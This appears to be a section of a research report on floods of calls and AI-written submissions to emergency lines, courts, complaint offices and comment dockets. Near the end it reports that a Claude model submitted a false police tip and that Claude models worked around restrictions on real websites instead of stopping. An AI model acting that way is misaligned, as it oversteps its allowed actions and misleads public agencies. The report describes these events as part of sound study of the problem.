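People were attacking phone lines long before software could hold a conversation. In February 2021 the FBI warned the public about telephony denial of service against emergency centres, in which an attacker tries to keep distracting calls going for as long as possible to delay or block real ones (*Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations*). Attackers can do this manually, by using social media to urge people to ring a particular number, or automatically, by using software to place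 tens or hundreds of calls at once or in quick succession, often under forged numbers.

Neither manual nor automated campaigns need a machine persona, because real people make the manual calls and an automated call can occupy a line without a word. The FBI named political protest, extortion and harassment as motives, and considered the calls most dangerous if combined with a physical attack. In 2013 it had warned of a fraud in which callers posed as a payday-loan company and tied up an organisation's lines if it refused to pay, according to IBTimes UK's *US 911 emergency phone system vulnerable to DDoS attacks, say researchers*.

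An emergency centre under attack can't leave unfamiliar calls unanswered for an afternoon, as a business can. Trey Forgety of the National Emergency Number Association told Bookman (2013) that US centres receive about 600,000 calls a day and start by treating each one as genuine. A call-taker who believes a false call loses a few minutes and may send a patrol car unnecessarily, while one who hangs up on a real caller may leave someone to die. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) gives the profession's rule as "when in doubt, send them out".

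Blocking a suspicious phone is also risky. Guri, Mirsky and Elovici (2016) point out in *9-1-1 DDoS* that if malicious software is placing the calls, a block would stop the phone's owner from reaching 911 in a real emergency. They add that most centres had no built-in way to block callers.

### Attacks on emergency centres

*Telephony Denial of Service Attacks*, a case study by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the most detailed public account of a deliberate attack. It describes an unnamed emergency centre that received attack calls every day in 2020 and 2021, a dozen or more times on some days. The attackers, who were probably abroad, connected several call-takers to the same call and sometimes occupied six of them at once. Staff heard ringing, a recorded message, or a person talking over background noise. The sound was too unclear to follow, so they stayed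 on the line and asked questions. They realised what was happening when they recognised one another's voices.

A dozen calls a day would hardly register in a busy centre's call totals. These calls did damage because each one tied up several people who could not rule out an emergency. The attackers used muddled audio, and the centre detected no AI. A persona that answered questions might have held each telecommunicator for longer, but the case suggests that an attacker can waste a good deal of an emergency centre's time with much cruder means.

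CISA found that telecommunicators may be reluctant to hang up because they fear the consequences, and advised centres to review their rules on nuisance calls.

The calls reached only the centre's ten-digit non-emergency numbers, which alarm companies, other agencies and the public use for less urgent matters. An attack that prompted a federal alert in 2013 also hit an emergency centre's administrative line rather than 911, according to Guri and colleagues. One possible reason is that some internet calling services cannot dial 911 directly, which the FBI mentioned in an August 2026 update on hoax calls. Attacks on these lines can still affect people with emergencies if the same staff also answer 911 calls.

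In October 2016, an Arizona teenager tweeted a link to a web page whose code made iPhones dial 911 and hang up repeatedly. Morris (2016) reported that people clicked the link 1,849 times and that the 911 centre in Surprise, Arizona, received more than 100 calls within minutes. The county sheriff's office said the centre was in immediate danger of losing its telephone switches. Four agencies in the county received more than 300 hang-up calls over three days, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering*.

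According to SecurityWeek, the teenager claimed to have meant to share a prank that only displayed pop-ups and restarted the phone, but to have posted the wrong link. If so, this was a reckless accident and not a capacity attack. The teenager pleaded guilty to computer tampering and received three years' supervised probation. The phones belonged to real people who had not meant to call, and no human or synthetic voice was involved. Officials said the service was in danger of failing but did not say that it had failed.

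A month earlier, Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had published a simulation of a much larger attack. They modelled North Carolina's 911 network and estimated that 6,000 infected phones would prevent about half of mobile callers and a fifth of landline callers from reaching a call-taker. Real callers added to the congestion in the simulation because those who heard a busy tone kept trying, which raised the number of genuine calls by 160%.

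The paper gives 6,000 phones as 0.0006% of North Carolina's population, and IBTimes UK repeated that percentage for a nationwide version. Both figures are too small by a factor of 100. The state had about 9.2 million people, so 6,000 phones would be 0.065%, or one for every 1,500 residents.

The simulation is also limited as a forecast. Its network data came from a 2008 survey, and the researchers had to assume how callers would behave, including that 85% of blocked callers would redial. It starts after someone has infected thousands of phones in one state, which is probably the hardest part of the attack. But the researchers also assumed that staff would recognise each false call in about six seconds. A false caller who kept a telecommunicator talking for two minutes, the average length of a 911 call in Pennsylvania, would take up 20 times as much of their time. The simulation is therefore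 weak evidence about machine personas, and probably understates the harm that each of their calls would do.

### The Dallas backlog

Dallas's 911 centre was overloaded on Saturday 11 March 2017, though there is no sign that anyone attacked it. It received 5,352 calls between 3 and 11 p.m., nearly twice the usual 2,800 or so, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile 911 Disruptions in Dallas Offer Cautionary Tale*. That evening the babysitter of six-month-old Brandon Alex called 911 three times. Urgent Communications' *Dallas to increase staffing at PSAP after 911-related deaths* reported that nobody answered any of the calls, which lasted 51 seconds, 9 minutes and 31 minutes. Brandon's mother came home and drove him to a hospital, but he died that night.

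Five days earlier, David Taffet could not reach 911 when his husband, Brian Cross, collapsed at home. Cross also died. The centre received 4,802 calls during the same hours that evening, and at one point that month 360 calls were on hold.

The city first blamed "ghost calls", which T-Mobile phones supposedly placed without their owners' knowledge. City Manager T.C. Broadnax said these dated to the previous October, and both the city and T-Mobile believed they had fixed the problem in January, according to CBS News' *Dallas Mayor*. The city dropped this explanation after T-Mobile's engineers spent two days investigating in March, NBC DFW reported. The city and T-Mobile now agreed that the backlog came from abandoned calls, in which someone dials 911 and hangs up before reaching a call-taker.

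Dallas required staff to call back everyone who hung up, in case they needed help. On a busy evening, people who had waited too long gave up, staff spent time calling them back, and new callers waited even longer. A mobile phone connected to 911 cannot receive another call, so a call-back failed if the person was already trying again. According to the City of Dallas' *FAQs*, T-Mobile's system also redialled 911 automatically for customers who had hung up, and it sent the centre incorrect details, so staff sometimes called the wrong people.

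In the earlier waiting-line calculation, a caller who gives up shortens the queue, but in Dallas each caller who gave up created more work. An emergency centre with a call-back rule can therefore fall behind faster than an ordinary helpline with the same number of extra calls.

Nobody fully established the cause. T-Mobile switched off the automatic redialling, which suggests it had contributed, but the same problem had not appeared elsewhere. Urgent Communications reported that one of the people working on the problem said something unique to Dallas must be responsible, but they did not know what. The city said AT&T, which ran the centre's phone service, had tested the equipment and found it in order, but a city spokeswoman said parts of the 911 network were outdated. A Dallas Morning News editorial, republished by NBC DFW as *Human Failings, Not 'ghost Calls,' Leave Us Unsure That All's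 Well*, complained that City Hall kept changing its account.

The city brought in a dozen extra call-takers and another dozen people to return abandoned calls. Brandon's mother, Bridget Alex, asked why it had taken her son's death to get them when the problem had started in November.

The surges coincided with both deaths, and Broadnax accepted that the problem may have delayed help. The call figures can't show whether a prompt answer would have saved either person, which is a medical question. The deputy police chief also had no count of abandoned calls for either evening, so it isn't clear how many of the 5,352 calls came from people trying again or from phones redialling. The city said that it was meeting the national standard of answering 90% of calls within ten seconds, but a city can meet that standard overall and still have a disastrous evening.

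The Dallas case is good evidence that a surge of this size can leave calls from people in mortal danger unanswered. The city and its phone company also spent months blaming the wrong thing, even though they had access to the equipment and the call records. If a centre attributed a surge to AI callers within a day or two, its explanation would deserve at least as much caution as theirs.

### One convincing call

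Most reports of AI voices on emergency lines concern *swatting*, in which a caller reports an invented emergency, usually a shooting, a bomb or a hostage-taking, to send armed police to someone else's address. Swatting can kill people and takes police away from real emergencies, according to the FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide*. In Wichita, Kansas, an officer responding to a hoax call shot and killed Andrew Finch, thinking Finch was reaching for a gun. The caller, Tyler Barriss, pleaded guilty to 51 counts over hoax calls and threats around the country and received 20 years in prison, Fortune (2019) reported.

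Unlike a flood, a hoax like this occupies one call-taker for a few minutes, and the harm begins when the police set out. Hoaxes add almost nothing to the number of calls that centres receive. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) counts more than 850 verified hoax calls about US schools in the 2023–24 school year, or about five per school day nationwide, compared with roughly 600,000 calls to 911 a day.

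Floods and single hoax calls also have different warning signs. A centre notices a flood because too many calls arrive, whereas the FBI's 2026 update lists a lone call as a possible sign of a hoax, since many witnesses usually call about a real shooting. Extra call-takers would shorten the queue in a flood but would not stop a single persuasive caller. Contact Center Pipeline recommends that staff who doubt a call send help anyway and tell the responders about their doubts. This may make a fatal mistake less likely, but it still takes the responders' time.

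A hoax report can, however, cause a flood of calls from real, frightened people. When parents hear that police have surrounded a school, so many call that they can overwhelm the phone lines, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance.

Large waves of hoaxes also usually involve few calls to any one place. NPR (2022) traced calls from a single internet phone number to 125 places in 19 states, sometimes just four seconds apart. Schools, police, fire departments and emergency dispatchers made up 92% of those places. The caller was working through a list, so each place received few calls.

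### Synthetic voices in hoax calls

The best-documented user of a synthetic voice is a caller known online as Torswats. Vice reported that Torswats made hoax calls with a computer-generated voice at a time when false threats were reaching schools across the United States. Torswats also reportedly sold hoax calls and posted recordings of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*.

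In the charging document *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, the US Department of Justice later identified Torswats as Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. Filion admitted to more than 375 hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024 and received four years in prison, according to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. That is about five calls a week, spread across the country. His offence was making threats across state lines, which would have been the same crime if he had used his own voice.

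A synthetic voice doesn't necessarily mean that AI conducted the conversation. Speech software can read out whatever a person types, which disguises the caller but still takes up the caller's time. In other cases there was no conversation. Police in Tennessee arrested a student over two bomb-threat voicemails that appeared to be AI-generated and had led a school to evacuate, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Tennessee student arrested for allegedly making AI-generated bomb threats*.

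Two recent waves of hoax calls have led to charges. In August 2025 callers falsely reported shootings at about ten US universities. Prosecutors have charged a juvenile over some of these calls, including one about Villanova University in Pennsylvania, and allege that the defendant belonged to an online group called Purgatory, according to WHYY's *Villanova University 2025 swatting hoax*. In March 2026 someone made bomb threats against at least 17 high schools in Ohio. An 18-year-old from Oregon faces charges over dozens of such calls, according to the US Department of Justice's *Oregon Man Charged with Making Bomb Threats That Terrorized Schools in Ohio*. The department also alleges that the defendant offered hoax calls for sale. Neither prosecution depends on the use of a synthetic voice, and the calls in both waves could have been made without one.

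The broadest evidence on AI voices comes from a survey by the Public Safety Threat Alliance and a professional association of emergency communications staff, carried out between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 said their centres had handled at least one hoax call of this kind in the past year, including 68 who reported more than ten. The Alliance reports that 262 had encountered voices that seemed AI-generated, which would be about two fifths of the 641.

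This figure is a count of respondents' impressions. They mentioned a robotic tone, flat delivery and odd phrasing, but the experiments on synthetic voices found that listeners often mistake people for machines. The FBI's 2026 list of warning signs includes callers who sound strangely calm or seem to be reading from a script, and doesn't mention AI. A nervous teenager reading from notes could easily fit both descriptions. The figure may also leave out some synthetic voices, because staff would not have reported one that fooled them.

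The survey's respondents chose to take part, and two people from the same centre could both have answered, although the report treats each response as a separate centre. Motorola Solutions, which runs the Alliance, sells call-handling systems to emergency centres. The survey makes it likely that many call-takers have heard voices they believed were artificial, but it can't establish what share of hoax calls use artificial voices.

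The Alliance gives one specific example, from March 2026, in which a caller with an AI-generated voice threatened to set off a bomb unless the police paid $10,000. Diaz (2026), in *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, reported in November that hoax callers increasingly use AI to produce voices and sound effects. Together with the survey, these reports are reasonable evidence that swatters now regularly use synthetic voices. The reported danger is that a single call sounds more believable, and none of these accounts describes lines too busy for real callers to get through.

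AI scams can also prompt honest people to call emergency lines, and software that checks whether callers are human would correctly let those calls through. In November 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, received a call that appeared to come from her mother's number. The caller said someone was holding her mother at gunpoint, and the woman heard what sounded like her mother's voice in the background. She called 911, and police tracked the phone and stopped a car before learning that it was a scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025).

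### What vendors say about AI callers

Companies that sell protection to call centres describe a threat much closer to a capacity attack. Ben Colman is the chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells software that detects synthetic voices. In *VCAD Escalates the $25 Billion Threat to Call Centers*, he describes Voice Channel AI Disruption (VCAD), in which AI callers keep agents in long, realistic conversations and so leave real customers waiting. Because the bots make relatively few calls, systems that look for a sudden rise in volume would miss them.

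The waiting-line calculation makes this plausible, but Colman names no call centre where it has happened and gives no date or recording.

The $25 billion in Colman's title has little to do with flooding phone lines. It is an estimate by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, of annual US losses to voice-based fraud, and it doesn't include the cost of agents' wasted time. Colman also cites an average loss of $450,000 per deepfake attack and a finding that voice deepfake scams have hit 37% of organisations. These figures also measure fraud, which can happen without making phone queues any longer.

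Another vendor, TNS, classifies 9.8% of incoming business calls as "threatening", according to *Contact Centers Under Siege* (McCann, 2025). The article, an interview with TNS sales executive Maurie Munro, does not define "threatening". TNS sells a service that scores calls for this kind of risk, so it has a commercial interest in a high number.

Most of the attackers Munro describes want customers' account details. They use cloned voices to impersonate customers and have no reason to keep the agent talking once they have a password. Large-scale fraud can still strain a call centre. McCann writes that attackers place huge numbers of calls to get past automated menus and reach a person, which could amount to an unintended flood. Again, no named incident supports the claim.

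Neither vendor gives an example from a tax office, a benefits line or any other government helpline. The closest documented case is the emergency centre in CISA's study, whose non-emergency lines resemble an ordinary public helpline, but the callers there used recordings and noise. The claim that AI callers are already wearing down call-centre staff in long conversations therefore comes only from vendors.

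### No confirmed AI flood of an emergency line

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of conversational AI flooding an emergency line. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's report is about hoaxes and describes no such flood. In May 2026, Contact Center Pipeline said it expected AI-assisted abuse of emergency lines to grow, but it named no case in which AI callers had blocked a line.

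How much this absence means depends on the kind of attack. If hundreds of AI callers had shut real people out of a large city's 911 service for an evening, the public would almost certainly have heard about the outage, as it did in Dallas, though it might not have learned the cause. A smaller attack could go unnoticed, particularly if it consisted of a few long calls a day from AI callers that staff took for confused or distressed people.

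Record-keeping is also poor. In the Alliance's survey, 60 respondents could not say how many hoax calls their centres had received, and 277 said no central body tracked them. Centres often log hoaxes under general headings such as "false alarm", so even a careful search of their records could miss a pattern across several counties. To confirm an AI flood, investigators would need recordings of the calls and either the phone companies' records or the software that placed the calls. The centre in CISA's study had help from its phone providers and kept records of the attacks, but it could not trace the calls.

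## What measurements across dockets, complaint systems and courts show

Courts and complaints offices give each submission a number and a date and usually keep it, so researchers can count submissions over many years, compare services and, where the text is public, test whether AI wrote it. An emergency centre, by contrast, may log a hoax call as a "false alarm" and keep no further record.

### Eighty-four surges blamed on AI

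Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Japan, for government services under strain from AI use. They covered the same 13 areas in each country, such as benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services and then researched nearly all of them in repeated rounds. Schmitz checked each of its recommendations to keep or drop a service. The AI work cost about $200.

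Each case had to pass three tests. It needed a plausible mechanism, such as a chatbot drafting a complaint that people could submit online. It needed evidence that demand had changed as that mechanism would predict, and a rising total alone did not count. A government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or a legal journal, also had to have attributed the change to AI. The third test ruled out the most candidates, and 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed all three.

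Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Nineteen cases came from courts and legal services, ten from regulatory complaints and nine from benefits. In Germany, caseloads at some courts that hear benefits disputes rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts attributed largely to AI-written claims. Some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

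In 87% of cases, the mechanism was a language model producing legally sophisticated text cheaply. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 showing both changes. A *rate limit*, which caps how many submissions one source may make in a given time, would not stop a single 4,000-page letter.

Most of the senders in the dataset were ordinary people acting in good faith. Some wanted money they were not owed, such as Brazilians who claimed disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. In a few cases, organised hostile campaigns sent masses of records requests or challenges to voter registrations. The dataset has no field for whether the senders were real people, so it can't show how often machine personas took part.

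### Why 84 out of 2,288 is not a rate

Somebody had publicly blamed AI in 84 of the 2,288 candidate services, or 3.7%. This is not an estimate of the share of government services that AI has flooded, because the researchers found the candidates by asking the model for services that might be having this problem. The count also leaves out any office where AI doubled the requests but nobody remarked on it, and could include an office whose manager wrongly blamed AI.

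Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because governments differ in how openly they discuss their backlogs. All the prompts were in English, which may have made the model better at finding British cases than Estonian ones. Only one person reviewed the model's output, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

The evidence about cause is also limited. Only 25 of the cases have figures for submissions over time, and some of the increases began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that any explanation that doesn't involve AI would have to account for many officials and outside sources independently making the same mistake.

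That argument would be stronger if the officials' judgements were independent. But officials read the same news about AI, and a manager with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than a staff shortage. In Dallas, the city and its phone company blamed the wrong fault for months. Still, caseworkers read what people send, and one who receives a complaint citing a law that doesn't exist has better grounds for suspecting AI than someone who sees only the number of complaints.

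The format of a submission also affects which cases come to light, because AI is easy to notice in a long letter and almost impossible to notice in a form made of tick boxes. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why text generation dominates their dataset. The 84 cases are good evidence that public servants in many countries believe AI-written text is adding to their work, and it would be surprising if most of them were wrong. It is not known how many other offices have the same problem.

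### Which services are most exposed

The paper also includes a risk matrix, a list of 13 factors that may predict whether a service will be flooded and how badly. Five of them concern the likelihood of flooding: how well AI can do the task, how freely available that AI is, how easily software can use the service's interface, how much effort a submission used to take, and how much a successful submission is worth.

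Channels that have required effort are at risk because people who were put off by a difficult form may apply once a chatbot can complete it. A firm limit, such as one tax return per person per year, restricts how much new demand AI can add.

The other eight factors concern severity. Four describe how well the service could absorb a surge, such as whether standard data formats let software handle routine cases. The other four describe how much room the government has to respond. A surge does more damage if the budget is rigid, if the law requires staff to process every submission, if the budget assumes that many eligible people will never apply, or if each successful submission leads to a further cost, such as a benefit payment or a court hearing.

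By these criteria, courts and tax offices are among the most exposed services. The more serious cases in the dataset fit this description, including objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. However, the researchers built the matrix partly from the same cases, so this agreement doesn't test the matrix. They also did not score the 84 cases on the 13 factors. A proper test would score a country's services first and then see which ones were flooded.

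The matrix suits good-faith surges better than attacks. A crisis line pays its callers nothing and has no difficult form, so it would score low on two of the five likelihood factors. But someone planning a capacity attack doesn't want a payment, and might choose the crisis line because it would cope badly with a flood. The factors that make a flood severe can therefore also attract attackers.

Governments introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases, made submitting harder in 14 and changed the design of the service in 13. Most of these steps were small. South Korea's redesign, for example, was a service for checking that case numbers were genuine. Schmitz and colleagues describe the responses as apparently effective but did not measure their effects. One of their examples is Australia's fees for information requests, which they describe in one place as reintroduced and elsewhere as only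 under consideration.

### People without lawyers in US federal courts

Shah and Levy counted federal civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out those brought by prisoners. They also ran a random sample of 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
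|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year on average | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case figures are for fiscal years, which begin in October, and the average covers 2005 to 2022. The growth has continued, with 29,323 cases in 2026 as of May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

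Other researchers have confirmed that the volume is abnormal. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that in 89 districts the self-represented share of cases stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022. The 2025 share is more than seven standard deviations above the average for those years. The size of the increase depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, self-represented cases rose by 62% while cases with lawyers fell by 3%.

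Whether AI caused the increase is harder to settle. Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. One is that household debt grew, so more people were sued over debts and couldn't afford a lawyer. But this would mainly add defendants without lawyers, and their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 3,896 in 2025. The number of self-represented plaintiffs, who choose to sue, nearly doubled over the same period, from 19,705 to 39,167.

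The other explanation is political. In 2025 the federal government dropped or scaled back many cases it had brought on behalf of consumers and froze new civil rights litigation, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. This fits the increase in plaintiffs and could account for some of the 2025 cases, but it can't explain why the share had already jumped to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

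Georgetown Law's argument that the increase began before AI was in wide use is better supported. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which counted only plaintiffs, found that the self-represented share rose from an average of 11.33% before its AI cutoff date to 16.94% afterwards. But the share had already reached 13.06% in the last four quarters before the cutoff. Measured from those four quarters, the increase that AI might explain is somewhat smaller.

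Georgetown Law also objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not cover legal writing. Shah and Levy's own sample largely removes this concern, since Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. However, volunteers, many of them lawyers and journalists, had uploaded the documents, so the sample underrepresents people without lawyers. With 200 complaints a year, the 18% for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings, but lawyers filed some of them.

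Federal courts received about 247,000 cases of this kind in 2025. If 10.5% of the complaints contained AI text, that would be roughly 26,000 complaints. Self-represented cases exceeded the old average by about 18,000, so complaints with AI text could account for the whole increase only if about 70% of them came from people who would not otherwise have sued without a lawyer. That share seems high, because lawyers use AI too. Some people may also have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves, which no detector would find.

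The additional litigants are almost certainly real. Filing a federal case costs $405, and an invented plaintiff has nothing to collect. A preliminary check of surnames suggested that most of the growth came from new people rather than the same people suing more often. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a few local campaigns can't explain the national figures. Part of Vermont's increase came from a group of immigration litigants who chose that court strategically, but leaving Vermont out doesn't change the results.

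Self-represented cases also make more work for the courts. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of each case. By mid-2025 the average self-represented case produced 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, the total per court was 158% higher than before. Cases with lawyers also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so some of the extra paperwork comes from them.

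Even so, courts resolved about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases resolved in that time, up from 60%, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Either courts have absorbed the extra work or much of it takes little time. The number of docket entries can't show which, since a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 40-page motion.

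### Complaints and requests for information

The evidence from complaint offices is weaker, although some of the reported increases are much larger. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026. The bureau takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. Citing research by Schmitz, Chen attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI.

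The article doesn't give the number of complaints or the year from which it measures the increase. It also states the cause more confidently than Schmitz and colleagues, who write that their method can't establish AI's role. Companies that file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds existed long before chatbots and could produce a similar rise with templates. A count of complaints by sender and type would help separate these explanations. Until someone publishes one, the fivefold figure is at most a sign of abnormal volume.

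Chen also cites an analysis in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who found that applications to a dozen research funders had risen by 57% since 2022. This figure is easier to interpret because it has a starting date and covers several organisations. However, applicants for research grants are not typical members of the public, and they had reasons to apply more often even without AI, such as tighter university budgets.

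British regulators and councils have described the problem but not measured it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees the law that lets anyone request documents from public bodies. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) states that these bodies are receiving more AI-generated requests, which are more complicated and sometimes misquote the law. The ICO learned this from the staff who handle the requests. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council in Wales faces a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints.

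Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, reports that information requests rose as chatbots became popular. It suspects a link but calls the share written with AI uncertain. It is more confident about complaints to public bodies, and writes that AI is contributing to a marked increase in their number, length and complexity. The claim about numbers is harder to support, because an office can see that a letter is longer than usual but has to infer why more letters are arriving.

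Delays don't show whether AI is adding to complaints either, because an ombudsman with too few staff would have a queue even if nobody used AI. PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* reports an average wait for an assessment of 67 days at PHSO, the ombudsman for the health service and government departments in England, compared with about 35 days at the ombudsman for English councils and 25 days at the Scottish one. Comparing complaint numbers across several ombudsmen is more informative, since a housing scandal would mainly affect the housing ombudsman, while a chatbot could help people complain about almost anything. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* charts these numbers for ombudsmen covering finance, housing, legal services and other fields. A cause that affected all of them, such as a fall in living standards, could still be mistaken for AI.

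The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes information requests and the answers to them. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that publishing answers reduces duplicate requests, because people can find what someone else has already asked. This would help if 500 people wanted the same parking figures, but not if they each had a personal complaint.

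### Why two studies of comment dockets seem to disagree

US reports on comment dockets appear to conflict. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) warns that Treasury and IRS officials risk being overwhelmed by public comments, which sometimes number in the tens of thousands. Members of the public told GAO they had used AI to help write comments. GAO found that the IRS had no policy for mass or AI-assisted comments and recommended that it develop one. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found that almost no comments in two dockets were written entirely by AI.

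GAO audited the IRS's procedures and compared them with leading practices, so its warning is about how well prepared the agency is. High comment counts don't by themselves show that AI was involved. A proposed rule on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments in 2023, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*, but millions of comments reached the FCC in 2017 without the help of chatbots.

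The Technology Policy Institute, a US research group, ran every comment in the two dockets it studied through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The dockets concerned the replacement of old telephone networks and the licensing of satellites. They drew only 61 and 83 comments, mostly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as containing some AI text.

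These results are closer to Shah and Levy's than they appear from the institute's headline. Shah and Levy used the same program but counted a complaint if any of it appeared to be AI-written. By that standard, 13 of the 144 comments (9%) would count, compared with 10.5% of court complaints in 2025, the year both dockets opened. The samples are small and the people in them very different, so the close match may be a coincidence. But counting only fully AI-written comments makes AI use look much rarer than counting comments with any AI-written text.

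One of the mixed comments came from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. The program found almost no AI text in the opening sections on the company and on foreign ownership, but scored several later sections on technical rules above 50%. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for the routine ones. Both this comment and the institute's own article are AI-assisted texts from identifiable sources. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the article from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten.

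The institute acknowledges that a flood is more likely in a docket that attracts mass campaigns, where a large number of comments can look like popular support. Finding little AI text in two specialist dockets is therefore weak evidence about the tax agency's 44,000 comments. To estimate how common AI text is across dockets, researchers would need a random sample that included both specialist dockets and those that attract mass campaigns.

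Even that would not show how many commenters were invented. The nearest measurement is still GAO's survey of people named on comments, which dates from before ChatGPT and could not reach invented people. A researcher could combine the two methods by sampling comments, testing the text for signs of AI generation and writing to the people named. That would show whether AI text was more common among comments that the supposed authors disowned.

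On the sender's side, Schmitz and colleagues cite one analysis that classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini chatbot as help with government. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even that small share could mean a great deal of mail to public offices. The figure also includes requests from people who only wanted a rule explained and never wrote to anyone.

### False reports to complaint and tip forms

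People have needed little technology to flood complaint forms. In May 2024, Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, opened an online form for reporting suspected violations of a new law restricting which bathrooms transgender people may use in government-owned buildings. The Associated Press reported that activists sent thousands of hoax reports to hide any real ones. The form received more than 10,000 submissions in about a week, and Dougall said none seemed legitimate.

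The activists saw this as a way to protect transgender people from investigation, but it was still a capacity attack, because the term applies whatever the motive. Although the volume was abnormal and the reports were false, thousands of angry people could have filled in the form themselves, without AI.

AI would make more difference to the time staff need to reject each report. They can delete an obvious joke in seconds, but if a report names a real school, gives a date and describes a believable incident, they might have to call the school. Such a report could also cast suspicion on an innocent person. The voter registration challenges in Schmitz and colleagues' dataset carry a similar risk, because officials who accept a false one could remove an eligible voter from the rolls.

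AI can also submit a false report without anyone intending it to. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

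The Philadelphia tip was a single submission, and nobody had set out to deceive the police, so it was neither a flood nor an attack. It is still stronger evidence of AI involvement than any of the comment campaigns provide, because the company that ran the model identified the model as the source. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of AI agents navigating government websites by themselves in their 84 cases, but the tip shows that a model can do this, at least on a simple public form.

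The form's defences partly worked. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the tip had been marked as spam, so it probably took up little of any detective's time. But the police can't tell from a spam label whether a message came from a prankster, an advertiser or an AI company's experiment. Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

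## How well submissions can be sorted after they arrive

A spam filter was enough to catch one false tip in Philadelphia. An agency with 20,000 comments on a proposed rule has a harder job, because it can't discard comments just for looking odd. Its staff can group similar comments, check the text for signs of AI, examine how and when each comment arrived, and ask the people named whether they sent it. A helpline can also test voices and examine call records, but its staff may already have spent time on the call by then.

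### Grouping similar comments

The simplest tool is deduplication software, which groups identical and nearly identical comments. Richard Revesz, who led the White House office that reviews federal regulations (the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs), reported in 2024 that one agency had used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At three minutes per comment, one person could read those in 1,500 hours, or about nine months of work, instead of 15,000 hours for the full set. Revesz gave no figure for how often the tool set aside a comment that contained something new.

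Even a good sorting tool can leave too much to read. About 6% of the comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, but that is still some 1.3 million comments.

Deduplication tools also miss comments that make the same argument in different words, as AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out in a blog post for government customers. AWS has a commercial interest in saying so, but the weakness follows from how the tools work.

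The alternative is to group comments by meaning. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show one way. A program downloads new comments every day, and a language model turns each into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another program reduces each list to two numbers, so that comments can be plotted as dots on a chart, with similar ones close together.

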